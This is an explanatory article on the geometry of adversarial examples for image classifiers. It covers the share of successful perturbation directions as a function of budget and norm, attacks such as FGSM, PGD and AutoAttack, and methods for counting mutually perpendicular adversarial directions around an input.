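# The geometry of adversarial examples around an input: which directions succeed, how many, and how to measure them

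## What does it mean to describe adversarial examples as directions?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), reports that such changes exist for virtually any picture that an ordinary neural network gets right. Almost all the evidence comes from image classifiers. The same review notes that whether it carries over to language or tables of data probably depends on whether the distance between two inputs is meaningful for such data.

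### Points, directions and sizes

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so each is a list of d = 3,072 numbers. Each picture is therefore a point in a space of d dimensions. A classifier f gives a label to every point in that space, including the vast majority that don't look like pictures of anything. The labels divide the space into regions, and the decision boundary is where regions with different labels meet.

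A clean input x is an unchanged picture that the classifier labels correctly, and a perturbation is anything added to x. The misclassified points near x make up its adversarial region, and an attacker wants a perturbation that moves x into that region.

Any nonzero perturbation can be written as εu, where the direction u is a vector of norm (length) one and ε is the budget, the size the attacker may use. An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows why this split is useful. They moved a handwritten 4 along one fixed direction and recorded the label at each distance. The wrong labels filled long unbroken stretches of the line. If they had been scattered, knowing the direction would have helped an attacker very little.

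"Length" has three common definitions. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel, so a budget of ε means that no pixel may change by more than ε.

| Change to the three pixels | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
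| (0.05, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0.03, −0.04, 0) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.12 | 0.069 | 0.04 |

The first two changes are the same size in l2, and the last two are the same size in l-infinity. With three pixels, the perturbations within an l2 budget fill a ball, those within an l-infinity budget fill a cube, and those within an l1 budget fill an octahedron. The norms differ more as the number of pixels grows. Common budgets for CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 reaches a corner of the l-infinity cube, which is at an l2 distance of about 1.74 from the clean input, more than three times the l2 budget.

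### The set of successful directions

Fix x, a norm and a budget. The successful directions are

S(ε) = { u : ‖u‖ = 1 and f(x + εu) ≠ f(x) }.

This is, up to notation, the set that Olivier and Raj (2023) focus on in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* For l2, it is one or more patches on a sphere around x.

One can also fix the direction u and vary the size of the perturbation. The distance from x along u at which the label first changes is t(u), which is infinite if the label never changes. The smallest t(u) over all directions is the boundary distance γ, also called the minimal perturbation, and the direction that attains it is the worst direction. At any budget ε below γ, the set S(ε) is empty.

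### How an attack finds a direction

Nobody can try every direction in 3,072 dimensions, so attackers use the gradient of the network's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value alone increased. Finding it takes little computation and uses the same procedure that computes gradients for training.

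Suppose the gradient for the three-pixel picture is (2, −0.5, 0.1) and the l-infinity budget is 0.04. To a first approximation, the loss rises by the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. Each pixel can change by up to 0.04 regardless of the others, so the best perturbation changes every pixel by the full 0.04, with the same sign as its gradient entry, giving (0.04, −0.04, 0.04). This raises the loss by about 0.04 × 2.6, or 0.104. Choosing the perturbation this way is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the result is always a corner of the cube unless some gradient entry is exactly zero. An l2 budget limits the pixels' combined change, so the best first-order step follows the gradient itself, with most of the change in the first pixel.

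FGSM is only approximate because it treats the loss as linear when it isn't. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks bend considerably more along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which is a problem for a method that extrapolates from a single slope.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around x.
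2. Compute the gradient there and take a small step that raises the loss.
3. If the step has left the allowed set, project back to the nearest allowed point. For l-infinity this means clipping each pixel's change to ε; for l2 it means shrinking the perturbation to length ε.
4. Repeat, then start again from other random points.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard tool for finding adversarial examples. They ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The end points were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees as seen from the clean input. One run of PGD therefore finds one of what may be a great many directions. Mądry and colleagues also acknowledged that their runs could have missed isolated points with a much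 higher loss.

### Why study the full budget, and what that misses

S(ε) includes only perturbations of size exactly ε, so it leaves out a direction that fools the classifier at ε/2 but not at ε. For l-infinity, Olivier and Raj go further and keep only the corners of the cube, which leaves 2^3,072 candidates. They adopt the convention because it simplifies the computation, and they argue that it makes little difference because strong attacks nearly always use the full ε anyway.

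Theory gives this some support. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) derives that the worst perturbation lies on the sphere with high probability, consistent with the observation that PGD ends there for most inputs. For a one-layer network of ReLU units (which output zero for any negative value), *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves that at least one worst perturbation uses the full budget if x has norm at least ε or the network has fewer units than input dimensions. When neither condition holds, the only possible exception is the perturbation that cancels x, leaving an all-zero image.

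A ray that crosses the boundary into the wrong class can leave that class further out. Assuming that the ray stays there is convenient and often reasonable, but not always correct.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, meaning they trained it on attacked inputs with their correct labels. They used FGSM at ε = 8/255 as the attack. Around the thirteenth pass through the data, the network suddenly became accurate against FGSM and lost its robustness to PGD. When they tried shorter steps in the FGSM direction, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length and rose from there. So on many inputs, the ray entered a wrong region early and returned to the correct one before reaching ε, and anyone testing only at the full budget would count those directions as safe.

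Olivier and Raj saw a weaker version of this effect. Their network, trained against l2 attacks of size 0.5, looked slightly more vulnerable when they reduced the attack size to a little below 0.5. They suggest that, for some inputs, training had removed adversarial points from the sphere of radius 0.5 but not from its interior.

This probably happened because both networks had trained on perturbations of essentially one length. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with a different one-step attack, whose length adapts to each picture, the network still lost its robustness, but longer steps remained more damaging than shorter ones. Two cases aren't enough to show how common re-entry is, but an easy safeguard is to count a direction as successful if t(u) is at most ε. The two counts agree wherever rays cross the boundary only once.

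### An attack that fails proves nothing

Researchers usually summarise a model by its robust accuracy, the fraction of inputs that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried at a fixed budget. If an attack finds a misclassified point at distance r, then γ is at most r. If it finds none, there may be none within the budget, or the search may have missed one. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack.

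In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a published CIFAR-10 defence whose outputs were so confident that almost every entry of the gradient rounded to zero. PGD had no slope to follow and seemed ineffective. When they divided the network's raw scores by a constant, PGD found far more adversarial examples, even though this rescaling changes no labels and so leaves the decision boundary and every successful direction where they were. This kind of attack failure is called gradient masking. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that masking can defeat the search without shrinking the space of adversarial perturbations.

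Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that fail in different ways. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and one of these uses a loss whose gradients don't vanish when the logits are scaled up. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

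AutoAttack has since become the usual benchmark, but Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test. Attacks built for a particular defence can still do much better than generic ones. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced that defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% at 8/255. Numerical problems also persist. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting ballots, one of AutoAttack's components did not become steadily more effective as ε increased.

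Only a certificate, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label, can show that S(ε) is empty. Certificates require a lot of computation for large networks. They are also often conservative, meaning that the proof may fail even when the model is robust within the budget (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

### One drawing, three questions

Olivier and Raj illustrate their argument with a drawing in two dimensions, where the sphere of directions is a circle. In an example with invented numbers, two clean inputs, A and B, each sit at the centre of a circle of radius ε. Nearly everything around A has the correct label, but a thin wedge of the wrong class enters from the right. The wedge comes within 0.3ε of A and covers 4 degrees of the circle. Around B, the boundary is shaped like a horseshoe and comes no closer than 0.6ε, with the wrong class beyond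 it over half of the circle.

*Is the set of successful directions empty?* No, for both. Robust accuracy gives each input a zero and cannot tell them apart.

*How near is the closest failure?* A is worse off, with a boundary distance of 0.3ε against 0.6ε. This question is closely tied to the previous one, because the fraction of inputs with γ above ε is the ideal robust accuracy at that budget (counting failures anywhere within it). Scionis and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε.

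B is much worse off than A when measured by the fraction of directions on the circle that succeed. A random direction succeeds about once in 90 tries around A and half the time around B.

Measuring γ more precisely will not give that last answer. Olivier and Raj show why it matters with a hypothetical defence that removes 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every input. A strong attack finds the remaining 1%, so the defence scores zero, the same as no defence. That score is fair if the attacker can search freely, but it is less informative about attackers who cannot choose their perturbations so exactly.

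The drawing makes adversarial directions look easier to find at random than they are for real images. In two dimensions, a few hundred random directions would almost certainly reveal even A's wedge. But real images have thousands of dimensions, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that in most random cross-sections the boundary appears far from the image, so random directions hardly ever succeed at ordinary perturbation budgets. Random sampling is of little help with such rare events. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Measures of coverage have to work around this problem. Adversarial sparsity, for example, measures how far an attack must move from a random direction before it succeeds.

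## How does the share of successful directions grow with the size of the perturbation?

A model with a single flat boundary is enough to explain why random directions rarely succeed at budgets where attacks succeed easily. It also gives a formula for the share of successful directions, which is the probability that a uniformly random direction succeeds at budget ε. The formula depends only on the number of coordinates d and the ratio of the budget to the boundary distance γ.

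### From a flat boundary to a cap

Suppose that the boundary near a clean input x is flat and lies at l2 distance γ. The worst direction, w, points straight at it. The successful directions then follow in three steps:

1. A point is past the boundary if it lies at least γ away from x as measured along w. Sideways movement makes no difference.
2. The perturbation εu moves x by ε(u·w) along w. The dot product u·w is the component of u along w. Since both vectors have length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them.
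3. So u succeeds exactly when u·w ≥ γ/ε, which means that the angle between u and w is at most arccos(γ/ε).

The successful directions form a cap, a round patch centred on w on the sphere of directions. The cap's half-angle, measured from its centre to its edge, is arccos(γ/ε). No direction succeeds when ε < γ, and only w succeeds when ε = γ. At ε = 2γ the half-angle is 60 degrees. It approaches but never reaches 90 degrees as ε grows, because a direction at 90 degrees to w runs parallel to the boundary.

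The same condition gives the distance t(u) = γ/(u·w) at which each direction u first meets the boundary. A direction 45 degrees away from w needs a perturbation of 1.41γ, and one 84 degrees away needs nearly 10γ. An attacker who can use a larger perturbation can therefore succeed with directions much further from w.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, drew this cap for linear classifiers, whose boundaries really are flat. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, derive it for neural networks from two assumptions. They call a direction adversarial if at least one of the network's logits (its raw class scores) varies far more along it than along a random direction. The assumptions are:

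- **Sparsity.** With high probability, a random direction is not adversarial.
- **Critical threshold.** Near x, a path along an adversarial direction crosses the boundary exactly once, at distance γ.

Formally, they consider a perturbation whose component along the adversarial direction is βε. For small ε, the classifier mislabels the perturbed input if and only if β > γ/ε. This is the condition in step 3, with β in place of u·w.

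Liu and Wei prove this by splitting the perturbation into a part along the adversarial direction and a part perpendicular to it. To a first approximation, the perpendicular part changes each logit by no more than that logit varies along the perpendicular direction, which is probably negligible because of sparsity. Only the part along the adversarial direction then matters, and the critical threshold determines whether it is long enough.

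Sparsity is a strong assumption here. At ε = 5γ, a perturbation at the edge of the cap has a component of 0.2ε along the adversarial direction and 0.98ε perpendicular to it. In the model, the perpendicular component has no effect, even though it is almost five times as long. Liu and Wei support the assumption indirectly by noting that training on random noise gives classifiers no meaningful adversarial robustness. They also tested for the model's predicted sharp edge on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found it for most of them. But "with high probability" allows exceptions. If a second adversarial direction is perpendicular to the first, a perturbation that leans towards the second can succeed even if it lies outside the first cap.

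### How much of the sphere a cap covers

For a random direction u, let t be its component along w. The directions with a given t form a ring around w, and the ring shrinks as t moves away from zero. Working out the area of each ring gives t a probability density proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). Adding up the rings from t = γ/ε to t = 1 gives the cap's share of the sphere:

share = ½ · I(1 − (γ/ε)²; (d − 1)/2, ½)

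I(z; a, b) is the regularised incomplete beta function, which is the integral of s^(a−1)(1 − s)^(b−1) from 0 to z, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1. Most statistical software can compute it.

There is also an approximation that is easier to interpret. One way to draw a random direction is to take d independent standard normal numbers and divide them by the length of the resulting vector, which is close to √d when d is large. Each component of u is therefore roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. This gives

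share ≈ 1 − Φ(γ√d/ε),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. The two formulas then give:

| Budget ε | Half-angle of the cap | Share, exact | Share, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2γ | 60.0° | 2 × 10^-194 | 2 × 10^-169 |
| 5γ | 78.5° | 2 × 10^-29 | 7 × 10^-29 |
| 10γ | 84.3° | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 1.5 × 10^-8 |
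| 20γ | 87.1° | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 55.4γ (√d times γ) | 89.0° | 16% | 16% |
| 100γ | 89.4° | 29% | 29% |

The approximation is very accurate for perturbations of about 10γ or larger. At 2γ it is too high by a factor of about 10^25, but both values are too small for any experiment to tell them apart.

Each doubling of the perturbation budget multiplies the share of successful directions by less than the one before. Going from 5γ to 10γ multiplies it by about 7 × 10^20, from 10γ to 20γ by 200,000, from 20γ to 40γ by 30, and from 40γ to 80γ by 3. The share then levels off towards one half, since half of all directions point away from the boundary and never reach it.

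For an undefended network, a perturbation five times the distance γ to the boundary is realistic. Liu and Wei's search found adversarial examples for roughly half of all CIFAR-10 images at a fifth of the usual l-infinity budget. If the boundary is flat, expecting one success takes about 5 × 10^28 random directions at 5γ, but only a few hundred at 20γ.

### Why such a wide angle covers so little

A cap with a fixed half-angle covers a smaller share of the sphere as the number of dimensions rises. On a globe, a cap with a half-angle of 78.5 degrees would stretch from the North Pole to a latitude of 11.5 degrees north and cover 40% of the surface. The same half-angle covers 44% of a circle, but only 28% of the sphere in 10 dimensions, 2.2% in 100 and a fraction of about 9 × 10^-11 in 1,000.

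This is because the squares of a direction's d components add up to one. Their average is therefore 1/d, and a typical component has size about 1/√d, or 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image. About 95% of random directions lie within two degrees of perpendicular to w. The cap at 5γ spans most of the angles between 0 and 90 degrees, but it stops 11.5 degrees short of perpendicular and so misses almost all directions. To be inside it, a direction needs a component of at least 0.2 along w, which is eleven standard deviations above the mean.

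The share depends almost entirely on ε/(γ√d), so random noise has to be about √d times as long as the boundary distance γ before it succeeds often. Fawzi and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends it to nonlinear ones whose boundaries curve only slightly. Noise of that size is easy to see. If γ is 0.1, it changes a typical pixel value by 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

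### How well the formula fits real networks

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a simpler upper limit for a flat boundary. The share is at most ½(1 − γ²/ε²)^(d/2), which falls exponentially as the number of dimensions, d, grows. For d = 3,072 and ε = 5γ, the limit is 3 × 10^-28. The proof uses noise drawn from the whole ball instead of its surface, but this makes little difference because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to the surface.

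They also tested real networks, training one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. For each image, they used a gradient-based attack to find a successful perturbation. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was 2, 5 or 10 times the size of that perturbation. In the median pair of classes, at least one of the 2,000 succeeded for 0.17% of the vulnerable test images at 2 times the size, 2.6% at 5 times and 41% at 10 times.

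Random noise was much weaker than the attack, as the theory predicts, but much stronger than a flat boundary implies. If the boundary were flat, each draw at ten times γ would succeed with probability 1.4 × 10^-8, and at least one of 2,000 draws would succeed for about 0.003% of images.

Part of the discrepancy probably comes from the estimate of γ. Sutton and colleagues recorded the smallest successful perturbation along one attack direction, which can be larger than the true boundary distance. If the recorded value was twice the true distance, noise at ten times that value was really at 20γ, where at least one of 2,000 draws would succeed for nearly every image.

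That can't be the whole explanation, though. Fashion-MNIST images, which are small greyscale pictures of clothing, have only 784 coordinates. For these images, the formula predicts that 2,000 draws at ten times γ will expose about 99% of them, but the measured figure was 57%. Correcting an overestimate of γ would only widen this gap. A boundary that bends away from the clean input would narrow it, and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) found that boundaries tend to bend that way in ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks.

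The cap formula is more accurate when the share is not extremely small. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) looked for the noise size at which 1.5% of random draws change the label. They fitted one constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits and applied it unchanged to VGG-19, a deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They report that the fitted formula accurately predicted the measurements on 200 photographs. For l2 noise, it gives a 1.5% point of about 0.51√d times γ, compared with 0.46√d times γ from the cap formula.

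The cap model therefore predicts well how large random noise must be to succeed a few per cent of the time. The tiny shares it predicts at small budgets are much less reliable, because a slight error in γ, or a few successful directions that the model leaves out, would make them wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### What several caps add

Liu and Wei note that a clean input may have several separate caps around it, one for each distinct adversarial direction. Two caps overlap unless their centres are more than twice the half-angle apart, and three directions can't all be more than 120 degrees from one another. So if the boundaries are all at distance γ, three or more caps can be fully separate only at budgets below 2γ.

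At somewhat larger budgets, the caps overlap so little that their total share is close to the sum of their individual shares. A random direction's components along two perpendicular centres are almost independent, so if each cap covers a share s of the sphere, the overlap covers only about s². Nine caps with perpendicular centres, one for the boundary with each of the other CIFAR-10 classes, would raise the share at 20γ from 0.28% to about 2.5%.

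When each cap is tiny, increasing the budget raises the share of successful directions much more than adding caps does. Reaching a share of one in a million would take about 5 × 10^22 caps at a budget of 5γ, while a single cap is enough at 12γ.

Extra boundaries change the share of successful directions at very large budgets, because the limit of one half applies only to a single flat boundary. With two perpendicular boundaries, the limit is three quarters. If x lies between two parallel boundaries, almost every direction eventually succeeds.

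### The same boundary under other norms

So far, the size of a perturbation has meant its l2 length, but other norms favour other directions. Let m be the correct label's lead, its score minus that of its closest competitor. Let g be the gradient whose entry gᵢ is the rate at which this lead shrinks as the value of pixel i rises. A perturbation δ then reduces the lead by g·δ, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ, and succeeds when this reduction reaches m. This calculation is exact for a linear classifier and a first-order approximation for a network.

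Under an l-infinity budget, the best direction is the sign direction that FGSM uses, which changes every pixel by the full ε. Each pixel then contributes its maximum, ε|gᵢ|, and the total gain is ε times the l1 norm of g. Under an l1 budget, the gain is greatest when the whole budget goes to the pixel whose gradient entry has the largest absolute value, and it equals ε times that value.

These are two cases of the dual-norm rule. Zhao states that the largest gain under an lp budget of ε is ε‖g‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. So l-infinity pairs with l1, and l2 pairs with itself. Dividing the lead m by the dual norm gives the distance to a flat boundary, m/‖g‖q. Franceschi and colleagues prove the l-infinity case geometrically, by showing that as a cube grows around x, a corner is always among the first points of the cube to touch the boundary.

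For the three-pixel gradient (2, −0.5, 0.1) used earlier to explain FGSM, the largest gains are 2.6ε under l-infinity, 2.06ε under l2 and 2ε under l1. The differences are small because the example has only three pixels and one has a much larger gradient than the others.

### Random corners against the sign direction

A random corner of the cube moves each pixel up or down by ε with equal probability. The gain is then ε times the sum of the gradient entries with random signs. Most of the terms cancel, so the gain has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖g‖₂. The sign direction therefore has a larger gain than a typical random corner by a factor of ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂.

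This ratio measures how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels. It is 1 if the whole gradient is on a single pixel and √d if all the entries are equally large. Two invented gradients for a CIFAR-10 image show the extremes. Both have an l2 norm of 55.4, and in both cases the lead to overcome is 10.

| | Even gradient: 3,072 entries of 1 | Concentrated gradient: one entry of 55.4 |
|---|---|---|
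| l2 boundary distance | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| l-infinity boundary distance | 0.0033 (0.8/255) | 0.18 (46/255) |
| l1 boundary distance | 10 | 0.18 |
| Gain from the sign direction at 8/255 | 96 | 1.7 |
| Typical gain from a random corner at 8/255 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Under l2, the two inputs have the same share of successful directions at every budget. Under l-infinity at 8/255, the sign direction produces nearly ten times the change needed to overcome the lead of the input with the even gradient, yet only about four random corners in a billion succeed. For the input with the concentrated gradient, no corner succeeds at 8/255. The share jumps to half when the budget reaches 46/255, because only one pixel matters and a random corner has the right sign there half the time.

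Unless a few pixels dominate, the share of successful corners is roughly

1 − Φ((γ∞/ε) · ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂),

where γ∞ is the l-infinity boundary distance. This is the earlier approximation with ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ in place of √d. For the even gradient at five times γ∞, the condition is easy to state: a corner succeeds if at least 60% of its signs are right. A random corner gets about half of them right, give or take 1%. The chance of reaching 60% is about 4 × 10^-29, close to the share for the l2 cap at the same ratio.

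Real gradients are somewhere between these extremes. If the entries were independent normal numbers, the ratio would be about 0.8√d, or 44 for a CIFAR-10 image. Franceschi and colleagues show that the same ratio applies, up to a constant factor, to noise drawn from the whole cube instead of its corners. More generally, they show that random lp noise must be larger than the worst-case perturbation by a factor of order d^(1/p)‖g‖q/‖g‖₂. For l2 this factor is √d for any gradient. For l1 and a random gradient it is about √(2d ln d), or 222 for a CIFAR-10 image. The gap is wider under l1 because random noise spreads over all the pixels, while the best attack uses one.

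Franceschi and colleagues also considered an everyday form of l-infinity noise, the rounding errors from storing an image with fewer bits, which behave much like random noise from a cube. Their formula predicts that networks will tolerate a lot of this noise. Of 8,000 photographs, most kept their VGG-19 label when stored with only 3 bits, although they looked badly distorted.

### Do l1 attacks need to concentrate their changes?

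The dual-norm rule suggests that an l1 attack should spend its whole budget on a few pixels, so limiting the change to any one pixel should weaken it badly. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested this in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*. They kept the l1 budget fixed (4 for CIFAR images and 20 for the larger ImageNet photographs) and limited the change to each pixel value, with limits from 64/255 down to 2/255. They ran three established l1 attacks on six ordinarily trained networks and looked for the tightest limit at which each attack kept at least 95% of its success rate.

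A limit of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 combinations, and in two the limit was 2/255. At the selected limits, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, partly because the selection rule required at least 95%. The limits' effect on the perturbations is more informative. The largest change to any single value fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of altered values, (‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂)², nearly tripled. This number is the square of the ratio that measures how evenly a gradient is spread.

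The dual-norm rule still holds, but it gives only the best direction, not how much worse the others are. With an l1 budget of 4 and a limit of 16/255 per value, an attack must spread its budget over at least 64 values. If the gradient's entries were normally distributed, the 64 largest would average roughly 70% of the largest, so the attack would lose about 30% of its first-order gain. It would still succeed if the remaining 70% were enough.

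The attack has to search within the limit from the start. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished perturbations on CIFAR-10 to 16/255, the success rate of one attack fell to 47% and that of another to 4%. Both attacks reached about 92% when they could redistribute the budget during the search, which let them find different successful directions.

Two findings qualify this result. First, one attack on an ImageNet network succeeded on 63.5% of images without a limit and on 78.75% with a limit of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the limit is also allowed without it, so the unlimited search must have missed many successes. Some baselines are therefore too low, which makes the limited attacks look better by comparison. Second, results on adversarially trained networks were mixed. On two networks trained against l-infinity attacks, the strongest l1 attack tested kept less than 95%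 of its success under every limit. For those networks, large changes to individual pixels seem to matter.

### Directions that leave the range of valid pixels

A sphere around x includes many points that are not images, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A pixel value xᵢ can rise by at most 1 − xᵢ and fall by at most xᵢ, whatever the perturbation budget.

Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 changes the best perturbation as well as the share of successful directions. Suppose the three pixels with gradient (2, −0.5, 0.1) have the values 0.99, 0.5 and 0, and the l-infinity budget is 0.04. The first pixel, which contributes most of the gain, can rise by only 0.01, so the best achievable gain drops from 0.104 to 0.044. Under l1, the ideal attack puts the whole budget on one value, which is impossible if the budget is above 1 because no value can change by more than 1. Using a budget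 of 4 in full requires changing at least four values, and usually more, since few pixels can move through the full range.

The effect on random directions can be far greater. If one value is exactly 0 or 1, half of all directions push it out of range. With ten such values, about one direction in a thousand keeps them all in range, and many pictures have far more than ten. Attack software usually clips the result to the valid range, which changes the perturbation's direction and makes it shorter than ε. The share of successful directions therefore depends on whether the tester discards invalid directions, clips the results, or ignores the pixel range, as in the cap formula.

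Around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues sampled random combinations of a limited set of directions that reach the decision boundary at a short distance. They reported a boundary distance only if the crossing point was a valid image, which was true for at least 40% of the sampled directions in an ordinarily trained network and at least 60% in an adversarially trained one. The share would probably be much lower for directions drawn from the whole sphere, since the boundary is typically much further away along them.

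## How many independent directions succeed around one input?

Most directions in a cap are nearly identical to others in it. If a direction succeeds by even a small margin, every direction very close to it also succeeds, so counting them all would not show how many different ways there are to fool the classifier. Counting only mutually perpendicular directions avoids this problem. Such directions have no component in common, so a filter that removes everything along one of them leaves the others intact.

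In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) introduced a method for finding many perpendicular directions at once. They wanted to explain transfer, where an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Transfer lets an attacker who can't see inside a model train a substitute, make adversarial examples for it, and use them against the original. They hypothesized that two models' sets of successful perturbations are more likely to overlap when they span more dimensions.

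### How many perpendicular directions fit in a cap

The method uses the following lemma. Let w be a unit vector and let 0 < α ≤ 1. The largest number of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that can each have a component of at least α along w is the smaller of d and ⌊1/α²⌋.

No larger number can fit:

1. Take k perpendicular unit vectors. By Pythagoras, the squares of w's components along them add up to at most the squared length of w, which is 1.
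2. Each component is at least α, so each square is at least α². Therefore kα² ≤ 1, which means k ≤ 1/α².
3. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular vectors, so k ≤ d as well.

That number always does fit:

1. Let k be the limit just found, and pick k of the coordinate axes. The vector z with entry 1/√k on each of these axes and zero elsewhere has length one, and its component along each chosen axis is 1/√k.
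2. Rotate the whole space so that z lands on w. The axes stay perpendicular, and each now has a component of 1/√k along w.
3. Since k ≤ 1/α², this component is at least α.

In three dimensions, the best arrangement is the three edges that meet at one corner of a cube, with w running along the diagonal to the opposite corner. Each edge is 54.7 degrees from the diagonal.

With a single flat boundary, a direction succeeds when its component along the worst direction is at least γ/ε. Setting α = γ/ε gives the number of perpendicular successful directions:

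k = (ε/γ)², rounded down, or d if that is smaller.

Liu and Wei derive the same formula from the shape formed by the perturbations' endpoints. Perturbations of length ε along k perpendicular directions end at the corners of a regular simplex, the counterpart of a triangle or tetrahedron in higher dimensions. The centre of this simplex is ε/√k from the clean input, so the corners can all be past the boundary only if ε/√k is at least γ. Unlike the lemma, which covers every arrangement, their argument covers only this symmetrical one.

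At ε = γ, one direction succeeds. A second perpendicular direction fits at 1.41γ, 25 fit at 5γ, and 100 fit at 10γ. For a CIFAR-10 image, all 3,072 fit once the budget reaches √d times γ, or about 55.4γ. Over most of this range, the cap still covers a very small share of the sphere. At 20γ, where 400 perpendicular directions fit, it covers only 0.28%.

### From the lemma to a method

For a real network, neither w nor γ is known in advance. The gradient-aligned adversarial subspace method, or GAAS, estimates them from the gradient g of the loss:

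1. Choose a rise in the loss, s, that might be enough to change the label.
2. To a first approximation, the perturbation εu raises the loss by ε(g·u). So u needs a component of at least s/(ε‖g‖₂) along the direction of g.
3. Use this value as α, and build the largest set of perpendicular directions by the rotation described above.
4. Add each perturbation to the input and count how many the network mislabels. Since the right value of s is unknown, repeat with several values and keep the one that gives the most successes.

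The ratio s/‖g‖₂ is the first-order estimate of how far x must move for the loss to rise by s. If s is just enough to change the label, this distance is γ, and α is again γ/ε.

The paper's text inverts this ratio, printing it as ε‖g‖₂/s, which exceeds 1 whenever the budget is more than enough and so falls outside the range the lemma covers. The count rises with the square of the budget and falls with the square of the required loss, but the text reverses both trends. The error probably did not affect the experiments, because GAAS tries several values of s and counts only perturbations that make the network mislabel the input. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) states the relation correctly.

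### The first counts

Tramèr and colleagues ran GAAS on MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with an l2 budget of 5. This is a large budget, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. They built the perturbations on a source network and tested them on a target network with a different design. They used one pair of fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and one pair of convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time.

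| | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fooled the source (average) | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fooled the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points in the spanned space that fooled the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random points in the spanned space that fooled the target | 89% | 63% |

For the most vulnerable digits, they found more than 200 directions.

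These counts are higher than we would expect from the lemma. For a closely related fully connected network, the measured distance to the boundary along the gradient averaged 1.64. A budget of 5 is about three times that distance, which allows only nine directions if the boundary is flat. Part of the gap may come from averaging, since a few inputs very near the boundary can raise the mean count a lot. The true γ may also be smaller than the distance along the gradient.

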